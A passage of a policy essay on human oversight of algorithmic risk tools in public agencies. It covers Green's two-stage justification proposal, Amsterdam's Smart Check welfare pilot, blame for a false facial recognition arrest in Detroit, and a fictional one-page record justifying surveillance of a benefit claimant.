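Green also argues that rules requiring oversight make it seem safe for an agency to use a tool that it shouldn't be using at all, a criticism that would hold even if reviewers were excellent. Austria's employment service, for example, praised its jobseeker model as objective and precise, but called it a mere "second opinion" when critics pointed to its limits. The same tension appears in a 2016 Wisconsin judgment that let judges consider a risk score at sentencing, provided that it did not determine the sentence. The court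 upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed it anyway. But a score is useful only if it changes some decisions, and the judge's freedom to ignore it is not enough to justify using it that way.

On this view, an agency whose reviewers must clear 70 percent of its flags should improve the model or stop using it. That seems right if a flag leads to a suspension, but it is too strict if a flag only prompts a look at existing records, since even imprecise flags can save inspectors thousands of pointless checks.

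### Justifying the tool before using it

Green would move the burden from the reviewer to the institution, in two stages. The agency would first publish a written case for using the tool. Green would rule out some uses however accurate the tool is. For the rest, the tool's role would depend on how much individual judgement the decision requires and how well the tool has performed in open, rigorous tests. The agency can rely mostly on software if the decision requires little judgement and the tool is reliable, but people should decide without the tool if the decision requires a lot of judgement and the tool is unreliable. In cases between these, people would decide by default, and the agency would add the tool only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

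The agency also has to show that its staff can oversee the tool. Green suggests laboratory experiments, first with ordinary people and then with practitioners, followed by monitoring once the tool is in use. In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the agency's case for the tool and can refuse permission. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

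Some of the evidence on child protection counts against Green's pessimism. Allegheny's screeners compensated for many scores that were too low, and children in the Colorado trial had fewer injury-related hospital visits when teams could see the score. Green acknowledges the Allegheny result but sets it against other research in which an algorithm's errors made experts' judgements worse. The Colorado result came later and is harder to dismiss because the trial measured what happened to the children.

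But the Colorado trial also supports Green's remedy, because the county learned that the tool helped by testing it rather than assuming that trained staff would use it well. No fraud agency has comparable evidence, and Swedish employment caseworkers made their results slightly worse on average by overriding their tool. The Colorado trial also suggests adding a step to Green's sequence. A laboratory experiment could not have shown fewer injuries, so an agency also needs a small randomised trial in real use before it expands use of the tool.

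Amsterdam spent about €500,000 on its Smart Check model, plus €35,000 for a consultancy. It tested the model for bias, corrected it and consulted widely. In internal tests, the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). But when the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model, it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, whereas the first version had wrongly flagged migrants and men more often.

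Accounts of this pilot conflict. Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed each application in parallel and that the model was no better at finding the right cases. Lighthouse Reports, which worked on the same investigation, says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two directly. According to a project overview on the city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, the model seemed to do better and produced fewer false positives. Lighthouse Reports' account of the flags deserves more weight because it rests on results broken down by group that anyone can examine. All three agree that the city stopped the pilot in November 2023 because it could not rule out discrimination.

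Green's second stage might have stopped Smart Check much earlier. A council of benefit recipients and their representatives objected in March 2022 that the model was disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. The city removed some inputs, such as age, but went ahead. Elected councillors heard about the pilot only in the month it was due to begin, and nobody asked them to vote on it.

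Stopping the model did not make the process fair, though. Caseworkers went back to screening applications themselves, and the city's analysis had found that they too were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Green treats human decision-making as the default when a tool fails its tests, but an agency should test human decisions in the same way.

### Who takes the blame

Adding a reviewer also adds someone to blame for the system's errors. Green describes how police in Detroit arrested a man solely because of a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed its users, and the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation. The department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the department's leaders had chosen to use the system, and the chief had said it was wrong 96 percent of the time.

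A benefit reviewer could easily end up in the same position. If four reviewers have ten minutes per flag and one of them upholds a false flag, the file will contain that reviewer's name but not the name of whoever decided that four were enough. Gilman holds agency officials responsible and thinks they can't use "our vendor screwed up" as an excuse.

The reviewer's name should stay on the decision, because the claimant needs someone who can explain it and reverse it. It is fairer to divide responsibility according to what each person controls. The reviewer answers for reading the evidence honestly, the manager for giving reviewers enough time, and a named senior official for the tool and its cut-off. Reviewers should be able to return a case undecided when they haven't had time to examine it, and surveillance should not start until someone has. Because upholding every flag is otherwise the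 safest choice for reviewers, the agency should also promise not to punish anyone who clears a flag for a recorded, sensible reason and later turns out to be wrong.

### A specimen record for surveillance

The record below concerns Mr D., a fictional recipient of a disability benefit. It fits on one page, so a manager can read it in full and a court can later see why the agency watched him. The manager does not see the risk score before deciding.

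| Entry | Specimen answer |
|---|---|
| Suspicion | Mr D. lays floors for pay. He says he cannot kneel or lift. |
| Facts beyond the flag | A customer's invoice of 4 February names him as the floor layer. On 12 January he told us he had not worked for two years. |
| Facts in his favour | His doctor says the pain varies from day to day. Payroll and tax records show no earnings. |
| Lighter steps tried | We wrote on 3 March and interviewed him on 17 March. He said his brother did the job and used his name. The brother did not reply to two letters. The customer could not describe the worker. |
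| What watching could show | Whether he does paid flooring work. Film of him carrying shopping would not settle this. |
| Limits | Public places only, on working days. No tracking device, no sound recording and no filming into his home. |
| Request and decision | Caseworker R. Hale asks. Office head M. Osei, who has not worked on the case, read the whole file for two hours and approves. |
| Would these facts be enough without the flag? | Yes. The invoice contradicts his statement, and our other inquiries have not explained it. |
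| Start and end | From 6 April, on at most eight days. Ends on 8 May even if investigators have used fewer. |
| Stopping early | R. Hale can stop at any time. M. Osei reviews the results after four days and stops unless four more could show something new. |
| Conditions for extension | Only if he was ill or away on at least half of the days, or if a new, dated fact emerges. A different manager decides, and records what more days could show. One extension, of at most eight days. |
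| Afterwards | We tell Mr D. by 5 June why, how and when we watched him. If we have not confirmed the suspicion, we destroy the film within three months unless he asks us to keep it. |
| Responsible for the flagging tool | Benefits director L. Brandt, who approved its use and its cut-off. |
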